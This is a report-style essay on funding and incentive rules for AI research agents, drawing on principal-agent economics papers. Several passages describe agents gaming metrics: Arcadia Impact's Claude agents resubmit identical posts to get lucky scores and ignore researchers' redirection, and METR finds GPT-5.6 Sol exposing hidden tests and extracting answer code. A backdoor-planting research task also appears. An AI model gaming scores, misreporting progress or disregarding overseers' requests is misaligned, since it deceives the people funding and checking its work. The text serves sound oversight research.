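A company that runs a research agent can usually write the agent's instructions, so it can require a report on every stage. If the stages were real, these reports would give the company the 14.6. But if the agent also defines the milestone, it can meet the requirement by reporting a stage the project doesn't need. On day 20, a company that accepts this milestone would put the chance of completion by day 30 at 63%, when it should be 26%.

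### Promising the full answer later

Senkov's agent can commit to a reporting policy for the whole project. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) compares an agent that can make such a commitment with one that can only decide what to reveal today.

In this model, the principal has one irreversible decision to make, and the agent wants her to delay it. One example is a drug regulator deciding whether to recall a drug. For the streaming company, the decision would be whether to shelve a method permanently. While the principal waits, public news that neither side controls keeps arriving. The agent must disclose whatever it learns, but it can avoid learning too much by running weak tests or none.

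If the agent can commit, its best policy is to promise to reveal everything at a later date. The principal waits because she expects to make a better decision once she has the full answer.

An agent that never wants the project shelved can't make this promise believable unless it can bind itself to keep it. The principal knows in advance that when the date arrives, the agent will prefer to keep her uncertain. The agent therefore reveals information only when she is about to act, and only enough to stop her. Orlov and colleagues call this "pipetting" information.

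In a simplified example, the company shelves a method when the chance that it is bad rises above 50%, and outside news has just raised that chance to 60%. The agent then runs a test that all good methods and two-thirds of bad ones pass. Out of 100 such methods, all 40 good ones and 40 of the 60 bad ones would pass. A pass therefore lowers the chance that the method is bad to exactly 50%, and the company keeps the method. If more bad news raises the chance to 60% again, the agent can run another such test. A bad method has about a 30% chance of passing three of them.

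Like Kamenica and Gentzkow's lenient test, these tests don't improve the company's decisions on average, even though every test is real and the agent reports every result.

In the equilibrium without commitment, the principal benefits from the agent's information only when the agent's bias is small. The agent then agrees that a bad enough project should end, and at that point it wants to reveal everything, so its promise of a later answer is believable.

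The two patterns can also follow one another. Orlov and colleagues describe a drug company that begins with noisy tests that are unlikely to uncover side effects. If bad news about the drug builds up, the company eventually runs a highly informative test and voluntarily recalls the drug if the test confirms the problem. A decisive test may therefore still come after a funder has seen a series of mildly reassuring results, but it may come much later than she would like.

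Drug companies can commit themselves by handing trials to an outside research firm. The model predicts that such trials are more informative on average than in-house ones but take place after a significant delay. A company could do something similar with a research agent by having separate software release the full results on a date fixed at the start. This would make the agent's promise believable, but the company would still have to make sure the date suited its own needs and not just the agent's.

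*Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of stopping problems, whoever controls the information can do as well without long-term commitment as with it. The controller releases information gradually and can't take it back. This information makes stopping more valuable to the other side, which keeps the controller from going back on its plan. The result doesn't cover the case that Orlov and colleagues study, in which outside conditions keep changing and the agent can't commit. A project whose value depends on a changing market is closer to that case than to one in which the only unknown is whether the idea works.

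### Choosing the measure before the contract

In the 11-day example, the agent filled its reports with meaningless events, which it could do because the company had already promised to fund any project that reported progress. *Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance* (Mahzoon, Shourideh and Zetlin-Jones, 2023) reverses the order, so that the agent first chooses the indicator and the principal then decides what to pay for each result. An empty indicator would then be a mistake for the agent, because the principal would have no reason to pay for it.

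A perfect indicator can also be bad for the agent. If it revealed the agent's effort exactly, the principal could pay just enough to cover the effort and keep all the gain. So the agent does best with an indicator informative enough to earn a payment but vague enough to make that payment large.

Suppose a successful project is worth 100 to the principal. If the agent works hard, which costs it 10, the project always succeeds. If it doesn't, the project succeeds half the time. The principal can't see the agent's effort or make it pay for failure.

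If he can pay for success itself, he needs to offer a bonus of 20. Hard work raises the agent's chance of earning it from 50% to 100%, and that increase is worth 10 on average, which covers the agent's cost of 10.

Now suppose the agent chooses the indicator and proposes one that shows a pass for every successful project but also for 60% of failures. An agent that doesn't work hard would then pass 80% of the time, so hard work raises its chance of passing by only 20 percentage points. The bonus has to rise to 50 to make the effort worthwhile.

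| | Principal pays for success | Agent chooses the indicator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures that count as a pass | None | 60% |
| Bonus | 20 | 50 |
| Principal's payoff | 80 | 50 |
| Agent's payoff | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 90 | 90 |

The principal's payoff is 50, the same as he would get by paying nothing and accepting a success half the time. The agent takes everything above that. If the indicator were any more lenient, the principal would prefer to pay nothing.

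The agent still works hard, however, and the total payoff is as large as it can be. The lenient indicator changes only who gets the gain. Mahzoon and colleagues show that the agent never needs an indicator with more than two possible results, and give conditions under which it can capture the whole gain in more complicated settings. The agent may therefore benefit more from proposing a pass-or-fail measure of a project than a detailed score.

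The model assumes that the agent can't change the measure after the principal has set the bonus, and that the principal knows exactly how often a failure will pass. A research agent that redefines progress during a run violates the first assumption, and a company that doesn't understand the metric violates the second. The model also assumes that money motivates the agent. That may be true of the vendor that supplies a research agent, but there is no reason to expect a bonus of 50 to make the software itself work harder.

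Even so, the comparison with the 11-day rule is useful. If the company sees the proposed metric before deciding what to do with it, it can refuse to base a project's funding on an uninformative metric.

### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

The theory describes agents that choose a metric to serve their own interests. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026), by researchers at the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact, presents three runs in which Claude agents did research on making AI systems safer. It describes what agents did when the metric was fixed, when it stopped being useful, and when it was badly matched to the task. The case studies were chosen to illustrate lessons the researchers had learned, so they can't show how often such behaviour occurs.

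In each run, four to six agents received a task and a description of the metric used to score their work. They submitted findings, each with a hypothesis and a result, as pull requests. A pull request is a proposal to add to a shared project. The system scored every submission on a held-out metric, computed on data or tests the agents could not inspect, and posted the score on a leaderboard. The agents could read each other's submissions and comments. A run usually lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

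The researchers also used check-ins to find out what the agents were trying to do. They copied an agent's conversation partway through the run and asked the copy what its goal was at that moment and whether it would behave differently if there were no competition. A second model compared the answers and the agent's behaviour with what the researchers wanted, then gave a score from 0, for an agent concerned only with the measurement, to 100, for one pursuing the intended outcome.

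The researchers acknowledge that an agent could lie in a check-in. The second question also suggests the answer they suspect, which may influence what the agent says. But they question a copy, so the original agent continues without knowing about the check-in, and they can also run check-ins after the fact.

#### A rising score with some luck in it

The first task was to teach a language model bundles of invented concepts, such as the colour red together with a dog and a triangle. A model that had learned a bundle could fill in the rest when given only part of it. The score was the model's accuracy on held-out data, provided its other behaviour remained coherent.

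The score rose steadily, and the human researcher, who knew the task well, reported that the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. The check-ins revealed some exceptions. One agent ended its own experiment to copy a competitor's. Another decided that the public metric was uninformative and began working directly on its held-out score. A third decided that differences in the held-out score were mostly noise, and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row, hoping one would get a lucky score.

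In the check-in, the third agent said it kept submitting because the competition counted each agent's best score, so every extra submission was another chance to raise it. It said it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

The agent was right about the incentive. If the noise in the scores follows a bell curve, the best of ten submissions of the same quality will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level. Hiding the test data doesn't prevent this, because the agent can keep getting new scores without seeing the data.

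The researchers thought these shortcuts didn't spoil the run. They were more concerned that someone who already thinks a run went well will ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find.

#### Agents that replaced the metric

The second task was to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, in a language model. The backdoor had to survive further training on other data and not make the model less capable. The system gave each submitted model a fixed round of extra training, then tested the backdoor and the model's abilities.

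The researchers had accidentally made the test too easy, and the agents reached the top score almost immediately. Each agent then chose to develop harder tests and used them to improve its methods. The agents eventually found a way to plant backdoors that random further training didn't remove.

The researchers considered this by far the most successful of the three runs. When they repeated it with one fewer agent, the new group also recognised that the metric was no longer useful, built stronger tests and tried equivalent strategies. The researchers' explanation is that the agents could no longer raise the score, so they were free to pursue the purpose of the task.

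The Arcadia run is evidence that research agents can choose good metrics, but not that a funder can safely pay them according to those metrics. The official score was already at its maximum, so an agent gained nothing by making its own tests easy. In the 11-day example, every event the agent counts as progress brings it more funding. The Arcadia run doesn't show whether the agents would have chosen such hard tests under that rule.

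The task itself may also have helped. An agent can find out whether a backdoor survives a given kind of training by trying it, so harder versions of the test are easy to think of and run.

The researchers still had to check the agents' work, which was difficult because the agents' descriptions became harder to follow as the run went on. One agent wrote in a title that a result "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". A funder reading this can't easily tell whether the new metric is stricter than the old one, even if the agent chose it well.

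#### A hundred and fifty versions of one post

The third task was more open-ended. The agents had to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions about AI safety were spreading to the researchers who used it. Language models judged the posts on several criteria.

The researchers had hoped that the agents would keep adding evidence. After about 150 submissions, the post had changed little beyond some wording and the order of sentences. The agents had worked out how the judging operated and noticed that the same text could get very different scores. One agent recorded 5.75 and 3.0 for identical content. All of them ended up resubmitting the same text until it scored higher.

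The researchers tried three times to change this:

- They asked the agents in comments to try something new. The agents made a slightly larger change to the wording, saw no improvement and went back to resubmitting.
- They changed how much each part of the score counted. The agents worked out that half of it now came from a simulated debate, ran debates of their own, concluded that the results were noisy and went back to resubmitting.
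- They supplied a version of the post that a human researcher had been writing. The agents submitted it, saw that it scored poorly and went back to resubmitting.

The researchers think the agents put their original instructions, which were to maximise the score, ahead of the later requests to do good research. This resembles the earlier cases in which an agent kept working because of an instruction rather than its own preference. A funder who wanted to redirect this project would have had to change the original goal, not just add a comment.

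A record score is a weak sign of progress in such a run, but it has one advantage over the events in the 11-day example, because luck produces new records less and less often, whereas an agent can clean datasets at the same rate indefinitely. If scores depend only on luck and never tie, the tenth identical submission has a one-in-ten chance of setting a new record, and the hundredth a one-in-a-hundred chance. On average, 150 identical submissions would break the first score's record between four and five times, with nearly four of those records in the first 75 submissions. Luck alone therefore produces a rising line that soon flattens, and a funder who required new records would eventually see very few.

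The researchers repeated the task with a different Claude model, a different number of agents, no interventions and 16 hours instead of 6. The agents again resubmitted identical text. One called this a "near-zero-downside probe", since resubmitting might raise its score and couldn't hurt its position.

The human researcher had dismissed this second attempt completely, but the check-ins showed some useful work. After restarting with an empty memory, one agent stopped resubmitting other agents' posts and collected data from an online forum about AI alignment. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately dropped this work and went back to chasing the score.

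The task may have encouraged this behaviour. It fixed the conclusion in advance and asked for arguments on only one side. The researchers suggest that the agents may have inferred that misrepresenting results was acceptable, and they plan to test this. The judges' scores also poorly matched what the researchers wanted, so the run is better evidence about using such a metric for an open-ended question than about research agents in general.

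In the first and third runs, someone else had chosen the metric, and the agents exploited it by submitting repeatedly until they got a lucky score. Luo and colleagues let their systems choose among measures and found no evidence that the systems deliberately chose flattering ones. A funder who keeps control of the metric therefore removes one source of trouble, but still has to decide how many times an agent may try and which of its scores count.

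### The same results under different scoring rules

Two published measurements from 2026 show how much a scoring rule can change the reported result. The agent under study did not choose the metric in either case.

The first comes from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks.

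The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the tests it was supposed to pass without seeing. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested using the same software.

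METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's attempts were the same. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. These tasks were already scarce. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

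METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It used other evidence, including benchmark results OpenAI had shared, to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. It also warns that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced a smaller gap. OpenAI had to review and approve the post before publication, but METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions.

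A model's behavior can make the choice of scoring rule important even when the model doesn't choose the rule. If GPT-5.6 Sol had never cheated, all three rules would have given the same result. Someone who knew only that the model had "passed" a long task would not know whether it had solved the task or merely found the answer.

The second measurement is Anthropic's index of how much of the company's AI research Claude carries out. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of this work as of August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude "leads" a piece of work if the work reaches AL4, meaning Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

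The figure depends heavily on where Anthropic draws the line. Claude at least collaborates with people on more than 90% of the work, and none of the work has reached AL5. Anthropic could therefore accurately report a headline figure of over 90%, 26% or zero from the same records, but these would give very different impressions of how close it is to automating its research.

Anthropic based the index on internal messages and other work records, and used its own models to rate the work. It acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A model from the Claude family helped place each task on the scale, though Claude didn't choose the scale itself. If that model tends to rate Claude's contribution too generously, the index will be too high. A rise over time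 could also reflect a change in how generously the model rates, unless Anthropic used the same rater and instructions throughout. The press reports contain no evidence that either problem occurred.

Asking people isn't necessarily more reliable. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of how people used Anthropic's models, which Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report, provided little evidence about the overall risk from automated research. METR's reasons included the sample size, the survey's framing and earlier findings that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

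METR published all three estimates and the rule behind each, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on how cheating is treated. A research agent that reported only one of the three could pick the one it preferred without misstating any result.

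## Funding rules that do not rely on the agent's reports

If an agent can choose which measure of progress to report, a company may do better to ignore the agent's reports. The company still controls what it pays, how much the agent may spend and when the money runs out.

The simplest funding rule that doesn't rely on the agent's reports is a flat deadline, but unlike Guo's cutoff rule, it doesn't let pessimistic agents quit early. Payments can also give an agent with poor prospects a reason to quit, so nobody has to ask about those prospects.

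### Why an agent hides good news

*Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) studies a principal who pays an agent for success but can't see whether the agent is working. The project is either good or bad, and at first nobody knows which. Work may produce a success, which both sides can verify and ends the project. It may also produce a private finding, such as a promising microscope reading that only the agent can interpret. A finding earns nothing by itself, but only good projects produce one, so an agent with a finding knows that its project is good.

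In Li's main example, the project has a 75% chance of being good. Each period of work has a 50% chance of producing a success if the project is good and a 10% chance if it is bad. Work on a good project also has a 10% chance of producing a finding. A period of work costs the agent 1, and a success is worth 8 to the principal, so she wants work to continue on good projects and stop on bad ones.

An agent with a finding will work for a bonus of 2, because a 50% chance of receiving it covers the cost. An agent without a finding grows more pessimistic after each period that produces nothing. By the third period, it puts its chance of success at 27% and needs a bonus of 3.68.

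Bonuses of 2.50 and 2.94 would cover the cost of the first two periods, but they would tempt the agent to secretly skip a period. An agent that hasn't worked has seen no failures, so it stays optimistic and expects the later, larger bonuses to more than repay its effort. A principal who could see findings would therefore offer 3.68 in each of the first three periods and reduce the bonus to 2 as soon as a finding arrived.

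This contract fails when findings are private, because the agent hides good news that would lower its pay. An agent that reports a finding in the first period drops to the bonus of 2 and expects at best to break even. If it hides the finding, it can work for the bonus of 3.68 in the next two periods, knowing that the project is good, and expects to gain 1.26.

### Bonuses that depend only on the date

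Li proves that the principal can do no better than announce one schedule of success bonuses in advance and ignore the agent's reports. The best schedule in the example is as follows.

| Period | Bonus for a success | Chance of success without a finding | Who works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.57 | 40% | Every agent |
| 2 | 3.61 | 34% | Every agent |
| 3 | 3.68 | 27% | Every agent |
| 4 and later | 2.00 | 21% or less | Only an agent with a finding |

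Li calls the first three periods the research stage and the rest the development stage. In the development stage, an agent with a finding breaks even and keeps working until it succeeds. An agent without a finding would expect a bonus payment of only 0.42 for work that costs it 1, so it quits. Because the low bonus keeps only agents with a finding working, the rule doesn't need them to report it.

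The bonus rises during the research stage because an early finding is worth more to the agent than a late one. A finding in the first period is worth 1.23, because it lets the agent work for two more high bonuses with a better chance of success. A finding is worth 0.84 in the second period and nothing in the third. The hope of an early finding already motivates the agent, so the principal can offer a smaller bonus for success at the start.

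The principal's expected gain under this schedule, calculated from Li's numbers, is 3.34, about 0.06 more than under a flat 3.68 for three periods followed by 2. If the principal could see the findings, the gain would rise by only another 0.002. Private findings can cause a larger loss. In another of Li's examples, they shorten the research stage from six periods to five and leave both sides worse off.

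Li shows that the same schedule remains optimal even when every finding comes with evidence that the agent can't fake, because the agent can still hide what it finds.

Li sees a similar pattern at the National Institutes of Health, the American medical research funder. The agency requires annual progress reports and uses them to decide whether a project continues, but it generally sets each year's funding when it first makes the award.

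The theorem assumes that the finding is conclusive. If bad projects can also produce findings, Li shows that a single schedule is nearly optimal when they rarely do, but has no general result. A promising result from a research agent is seldom conclusive, so a company shouldn't follow the schedule exactly. The warning about pay that falls after good news applies more widely.

The principal must also be able to observe success. Otherwise, an agent that succeeded in the first period would hide it until the third to collect 3.68. Li finds that, without discounting, the bonus must never rise when the agent can hide a success. With the numbers above and the same three-period research stage, the best schedule is then a constant bonus of about 3.56.

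### When self-reported progress is useful

Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, also study an agent that observes its progress privately, but their optimal contract uses the agent's reports. According to Li, the principal sometimes ends the project at random to get the agent to reveal what it knows.

The most important assumption is what the agent gains when it isn't working. Green and Taylor's agent gets a private benefit from shirking, so it loses something when the project ends, even if it had no hope of a bonus. The principal can therefore use ending the project as a punishment separate from the bonuses, and make it depend on what the agent reports. Li's agent gains nothing from an idle project, so ending it takes away only the agent's chance of a bonus, which the principal could do just as well by changing the schedule.

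The project in Green and Taylor's model is always worth finishing, so news of progress doesn't affect whether it should continue, but in Li's model a finding shows that more work is worthwhile.

The model that fits a research agent therefore depends on whether anyone gains from the work itself. A vendor paid for every hour its agent runs is closer to the agent in Green and Taylor's model. The threat of early termination would matter to that vendor, as it does to the startup in Senkov's model of interim deadlines. A vendor paid only for successes is closer to the agent in Li's model.

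### Funding before and after a review

A company that can't pay bonuses may still be able to arrange an independent review. *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review* (Liu, 2026) studies how much money to give a project before and after the review. The agent knows the project's quality and always wants more money. The principal wants to match the funding to the quality in each period, and her loss is the square of the difference.

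In Liu's worked example, quality lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the chance of a good review equals the quality. The agent states its quality at the start, and the principal commits to the following rule, where q is the stated quality:

- Before the review, the project receives 0.4 + 0.2q.
- After a good review, it receives 0.8 - 0.2q.
- After a bad review, it receives 0.4 - 0.2q.

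| | Stated quality 0.25 | Stated quality 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the review | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| After a good review | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| After a bad review | 0.35 | 0.25 |

An agent that claims 0.75 instead of 0.25 receives 0.10 more before the review and 0.10 less after it, whatever the review finds. Its total doesn't change, so it has no reason to exaggerate, and the principal can use its report without having to trust it.

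If she ignored the agent, she would give every project 0.5 at first, then two-thirds after a good review or one-third after a bad one. Her average loss would be 0.083 before the review and 0.056 after it. Under Liu's rule, her average loss is 0.053 before the review and 0.080 after it. Her loss is lower before the review, even though she knows less then, because she gives up some later accuracy to get honest information at the start. The rule reduces her total loss by only 4%, from 0.139 to 0.133.

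To get this small gain, the principal has to keep promises she will sometimes want to break. When a project that claimed 0.75 gets a good review, she must give it 0.65, although she now believes it deserves 0.75. The principal in Guo's model is never tempted in this way. An agent that preferred to have its money early would exaggerate, since the rule otherwise leaves it indifferent between exaggerating and telling the truth. And if the agent can influence the review, a good result no longer shows that the project is good. In a case like this one, a company might reasonably prefer the simpler fixed amounts.

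### Making a false claim unprofitable

Another approach is to make whoever claims a success pay for the test. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, work out when this discourages people from making claims they know to be false. If a trial costs the claimant C, a pass earns a reward R, and a bad project passes with probability α, a false claim earns on average

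αR - C

Suppose the reward is 100 and a bad project passes the trial 5% of the time. A false claimant who pays 10 for the trial loses 5 on average, while one who pays 1 gains 4. The trial is equally strict in both cases, but it deters false claims only in the first.

Bates and colleagues give the example of a drug trial that costs $10 million. If approval is worth $1 billion and useless drugs pass 5% of the time, a company with a useless drug gains $40 million on average by running the trial. If there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one and effective drugs pass 80% of the time, 56% of the approved drugs will be useless.

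The rule also covers rewards that grow with the strength of the evidence. The average reward for a false claim must not exceed the cost of the trial. Such a reward divided by the cost is an e-value, a statistical score that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the claim is false. Bates and colleagues prove that such contracts give the best worst-case result to a principal who doesn't know how common false claims are.

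The decision to run a trial is also evidence. An agent that enters only when it expects to profit must believe that its chance of passing is at least C/R. The chance that its project is bad and passes anyway is at most α. As Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, show, it follows that the probability that an approved project is bad is at most

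αR/C

With a reward of 100 and a cost of 10, a test at the 5% significance level guarantees only that at most half of approvals are false. Testing at the 2.5% level lowers that limit to a quarter.

This guarantee requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate. A second version drops that requirement but assumes that the agents, as a group, don't lose money. The overconfidence reported in ResearchGym and the Confidence Game is a reason for caution, because an overconfident agent will pay for trials that an agent with accurate beliefs would avoid.

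### When experiments become cheap

Automation lowers the cost of a trial, which weakens the deterrent unless the company changes the test or the reward. The table extends the example, and the values in its second and third columns are for a reward of 100.

| Cost of a trial | Average result of a false claim under a 5% test | False-pass rate at which a false claim breaks even | Reward at which a 5% test breaks even |
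| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | -5 | 10% | 200 |
| 1 | 4 | 1% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 0.01 | 4.99 | 0.01% | 0.2 |

If the agent can also repeat trials in secret until one passes, a false claim takes 20 trials on average to pass. The agent then gains an average of 80 if each trial costs 1, but loses an average of 100 if each trial costs 10.

Cheap experiments also make strict tests easier to afford. For a standard test with normally distributed results, lowering the false-pass rate from 5% to 0.01% while still passing good projects 80% of the time takes about 3.4 times as much data. A company can easily pay for that when the cost per observation has fallen a thousandfold.

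However, the false-pass rate has to count every way a bad project can pass, including by exploiting flaws in the test itself, which more data won't remove. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting such flaws. If a bad project can pass this way one time in a hundred, the false-pass rate is at least one in a hundred, even with a statistical threshold of one in 10,000.

The deterrent against false claims also depends on who pays for the trial. If the company supplies the agent's computing power, a trial costs the vendor nothing, so any reward makes a false claim worth trying as long as it has some chance of passing. The company could restore the deterrent by charging the vendor a fee for each attempt. If the reward is 100 and a false claim passes 5% of the time, any fee above 5 would be enough. With a fee just above 5, a vendor whose good method passes 80% of the time would still expect to gain almost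 75.

### Who takes the test, and with how much data

Some vendors are risk-averse and would turn down a gamble that pays only slightly more than it costs on average. Bates and colleagues show that the deterrent still works on them, because if a false claim loses money on average, risk aversion makes it even less attractive. But some vendors with good projects will stay away too. At a cost of 10 and a reward of 100, a project with a 12% chance of passing gains 2 on average, but its owner has an 88% chance of losing 10.

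The argument doesn't cover risk-seeking agents. An agent that cares only about its best result, as the Arcadia leaderboard encouraged, will run tests that lose money on average.

An agent may also choose how much data to collect. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, model an agent that decides whether to take the test and how large a trial to run, and pays for each additional sample. They prove that an agent whose product is worse than the existing one always picks the smallest trial allowed, because more data would cost more and make it less likely to pass by luck. A principal should therefore set a minimum sample size as well as a threshold for passing.

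Hossain and colleagues also show that a looser threshold attracts weaker products, while a stricter one can keep good products away, especially if they would earn little. The loss of good products is easy to overlook because a product that nobody submits produces no failed test. Using data on three categories of drugs, they find that the usual 5% threshold fits the median revenue in those markets reasonably well. They note that their model discourages p-hacking only insofar as data is costly to collect, so automation would weaken this protection as well.

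### Paying as the evidence builds up

A research agent often sees its results as they arrive and can stop an experiment whenever they look good. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) presents a design for payments that remain safe when the agent does this.

Suppose the streaming company repeatedly compares a new method with its old one on fresh viewers. If the new method is no better, it has at most a 50% chance of winning each comparison. The company starts an evidence score at 1 and multiplies it by 1.4 after each win and by 0.6 after each loss. For a method that is no better, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the score does not grow on average. The probability that the score ever reaches a level a is at most 1/a, no matter how long the agent continues or when it stops.

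A payment of r at level a therefore costs the company at most r/a on average when the method is no better. False claims don't pay as long as these amounts add up to no more than the cost of entry. With an entry cost of 1, Chugg and colleagues compare two ways of dividing the payments:

| Evidence score | Mostly early payments | Mostly late payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
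| 8 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Total | 2.8 | 7.0 |

Both schedules pay a false claimant at most 1 on average. The later schedule can pay a good project far more because bad projects rarely get that far. A method that wins 70% of comparisons would need 25 to 30 comparisons on average to reach a score of 8.

The agent doesn't define these milestones, so it can't meet them by cleaning a dataset. But the limit of 1/a holds only if every comparison counts, so the agent must not be able to leave out its losses.

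The payments also don't limit how long the project lasts. The agent pays once to enter, pays nothing for further rounds, and never has to return a payment, so Chugg and colleagues point out that it should never leave. Under their contract, the principal can announce her own stopping rule at the start, and a company that pays for each day of computing would need one.

### What a bonus could mean for an AI system

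All of these payment rules require a success that the principal can verify and someone who responds to the payment. The streaming company can measure a 10% improvement itself, but open-ended research, such as the work done by Kirgis and colleagues' agents, has no such measure. If the company instead pays for favourable reviews or plausible write-ups, it rewards something the agent may be able to produce without succeeding.

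The vendor is the easiest party to pay because it has the money for an entry fee and can change its agent if false claims lose it money. But the agent doing the research may have no information about the contract, so the vendor has to pass the incentive on to it.

A bonus could also be given as a reward during training, which might teach a model to stop when its prospects are poor. A company that uses a finished model can't do this. The training would have to reward only real successes, since a model rewarded for exploiting faulty tests could learn to do that instead.

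The company can also describe a bonus in the prompt. The language model in the Confidence Game experiments responded to payoffs described this way, and a model might respond to Li's schedule too. The papers on these payment rules support them with proofs, simulations and drug data, but none tests them on an AI agent.

Li's schedule also depends on agents losing something by working, which is why the low bonus in the development stage separates them. A software agent loses nothing by working unless someone creates a penalty. Without one, an agent with no finding would keep working whether the bonus was 2 or 0.01, so its decision to continue would not show whether it had a finding.

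A company could give the agent a fixed amount of computing to divide among several projects, so that more work on a weak project would leave less for the others. This helps only if the agent cares about the other projects or wants to save its budget for them. Kirgis and colleagues' main agents left budget unused, which is a reason to doubt that the prospect of more computing will motivate an agent.

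### Competing for computing power

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) proposes funding research agents roughly as governments fund scientists. A human, called the mayor, announces a call for proposals with a topic, a budget and a time limit. Lead agents, called principal investigators, either submit a proposal or decline and argue against doing the work. Three AI judges separately score each proposal on its method, its value relative to its budget and its boldness. The best proposals receive grants of computing power, and whatever is left unused returns to the common pool.

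This system awards grants based on agents' proposals, so a persuasive agent could exaggerate its prospects, as Guo's agent would. But the grant doesn't depend on the results, so a lab that reports a negative result loses no computing power and has less reason to hide it. The lab's reputation may still suffer, and if the judges can see reputations, the lab again has an incentive to report good news.

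Asaria and colleagues have built such a system and report that about ten thousand agents have done research in it, under a few hundred principal investigators. The labs submitted about 150 proposals, and a few tens won grants. No human had to act between the opening of a call for proposals and the first project reports.

It is much weaker evidence that the process chooses good research. The mayor asked the labs to improve the early training of language models. One lab reported that a model built from a smaller trained one reached the same quality with about 30% less computing power than a model trained from scratch. Several labs tested the underlying claim and didn't all reach the same conclusion. No one external has reviewed the papers, and the only account comes from the people who built the system.

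Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared their system with a central planner or with unorganised agents given the same computing power. They cite an earlier experiment in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced findings that were better and more novel than those of independent agents with the same budget. This is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of the grants. The judges also need calibration. Average scores for method and value were within a point of each other on a 100-point scale, but boldness scores averaged about twelve points lower. The researchers can't yet tell whether bold proposals are rare or the boldness judge is too harsh.

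One small call for proposals drew nearly a hundred. Human scientists have to spend weeks on an application, but these agents can write one with almost no effort. As with false claims, when applying is this easy, even a weak proposal is worth submitting if the judges might fund it by mistake.

Asaria and colleagues suggest an application cost, a limit on proposals from each lab, or a quick first screening, but haven't settled on any of them. An application cost would deter only labs that had something to lose by paying it. Letting labs keep some of their unused computing power would give them something to lose and a reason to stop failing projects early, but also a reason to ask for more than they need.

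## Fixing the plan in advance and checking the record

An agent that earns money only for verified successes still picks the hypotheses, designs the tests and decides which runs to show. A company can settle some of these choices itself before the work starts. It can also leave them to the agent and keep a full record to check the agent's report against.

### Registering a test before the data arrive

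Preregistration means depositing a dated plan, before the data exist, that states the hypothesis, the test and the measure of success. *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2022) presents a model in which such a plan helps only when the analyst and the decision-maker want different things, because someone who analyses data only to guide her own decision has no reason to cheat herself. The analyst in the model can leave out a result but can't falsify it. Because experiments sometimes fail, the decision-maker can't tell whether a missing result was hidden or never existed.

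Their opening example has two experimental sites, which here are two countries where the streaming company's agent tests a method. The company thinks the agent has a 90% chance of getting a usable result from the first country and a 50% chance from the second. Suppose also that the agent knows in advance which results it will get, the company uses a 5% test, and a good method has a true effect of two standard errors in each country. The table gives the pass rates under these assumptions.

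| Company's rule | Useless method passes | Good method passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test whatever the agent reports | 7.5% | 73% |
| Require both results | 2.3% | 40% |
| Look only at the first country | 4.5% | 57% |
| Let the agent register a test in advance | 4.8% | 72% |

Under the first rule, an agent that has both results can report either result or the two combined. If it picks whichever looks best, a useless method passes 11% of the time. Requiring both results prevents this but rejects many good methods only because one country's test broke down. The registered plan lets the company use what the agent knows about which tests will work, without letting the agent choose among results it has already seen.

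Kasy and Spiess show that, under the best rule, the agent first registers any valid test of all the results it might have. The company then applies that test and assumes the worst about every missing result, so the agent gains nothing by hiding a bad one.

The agent has to register its plan before it sees the results. If it sees both results and then registers the test they pass, the company is back under the first rule. Echenique and He (2021) point out in *Screening p-Hackers* that nobody can enforce this order when the data are already public. A research agent that can run a trial in minutes creates the same problem, so the company would have to withhold the data or the computing power until the agent has registered its plan.

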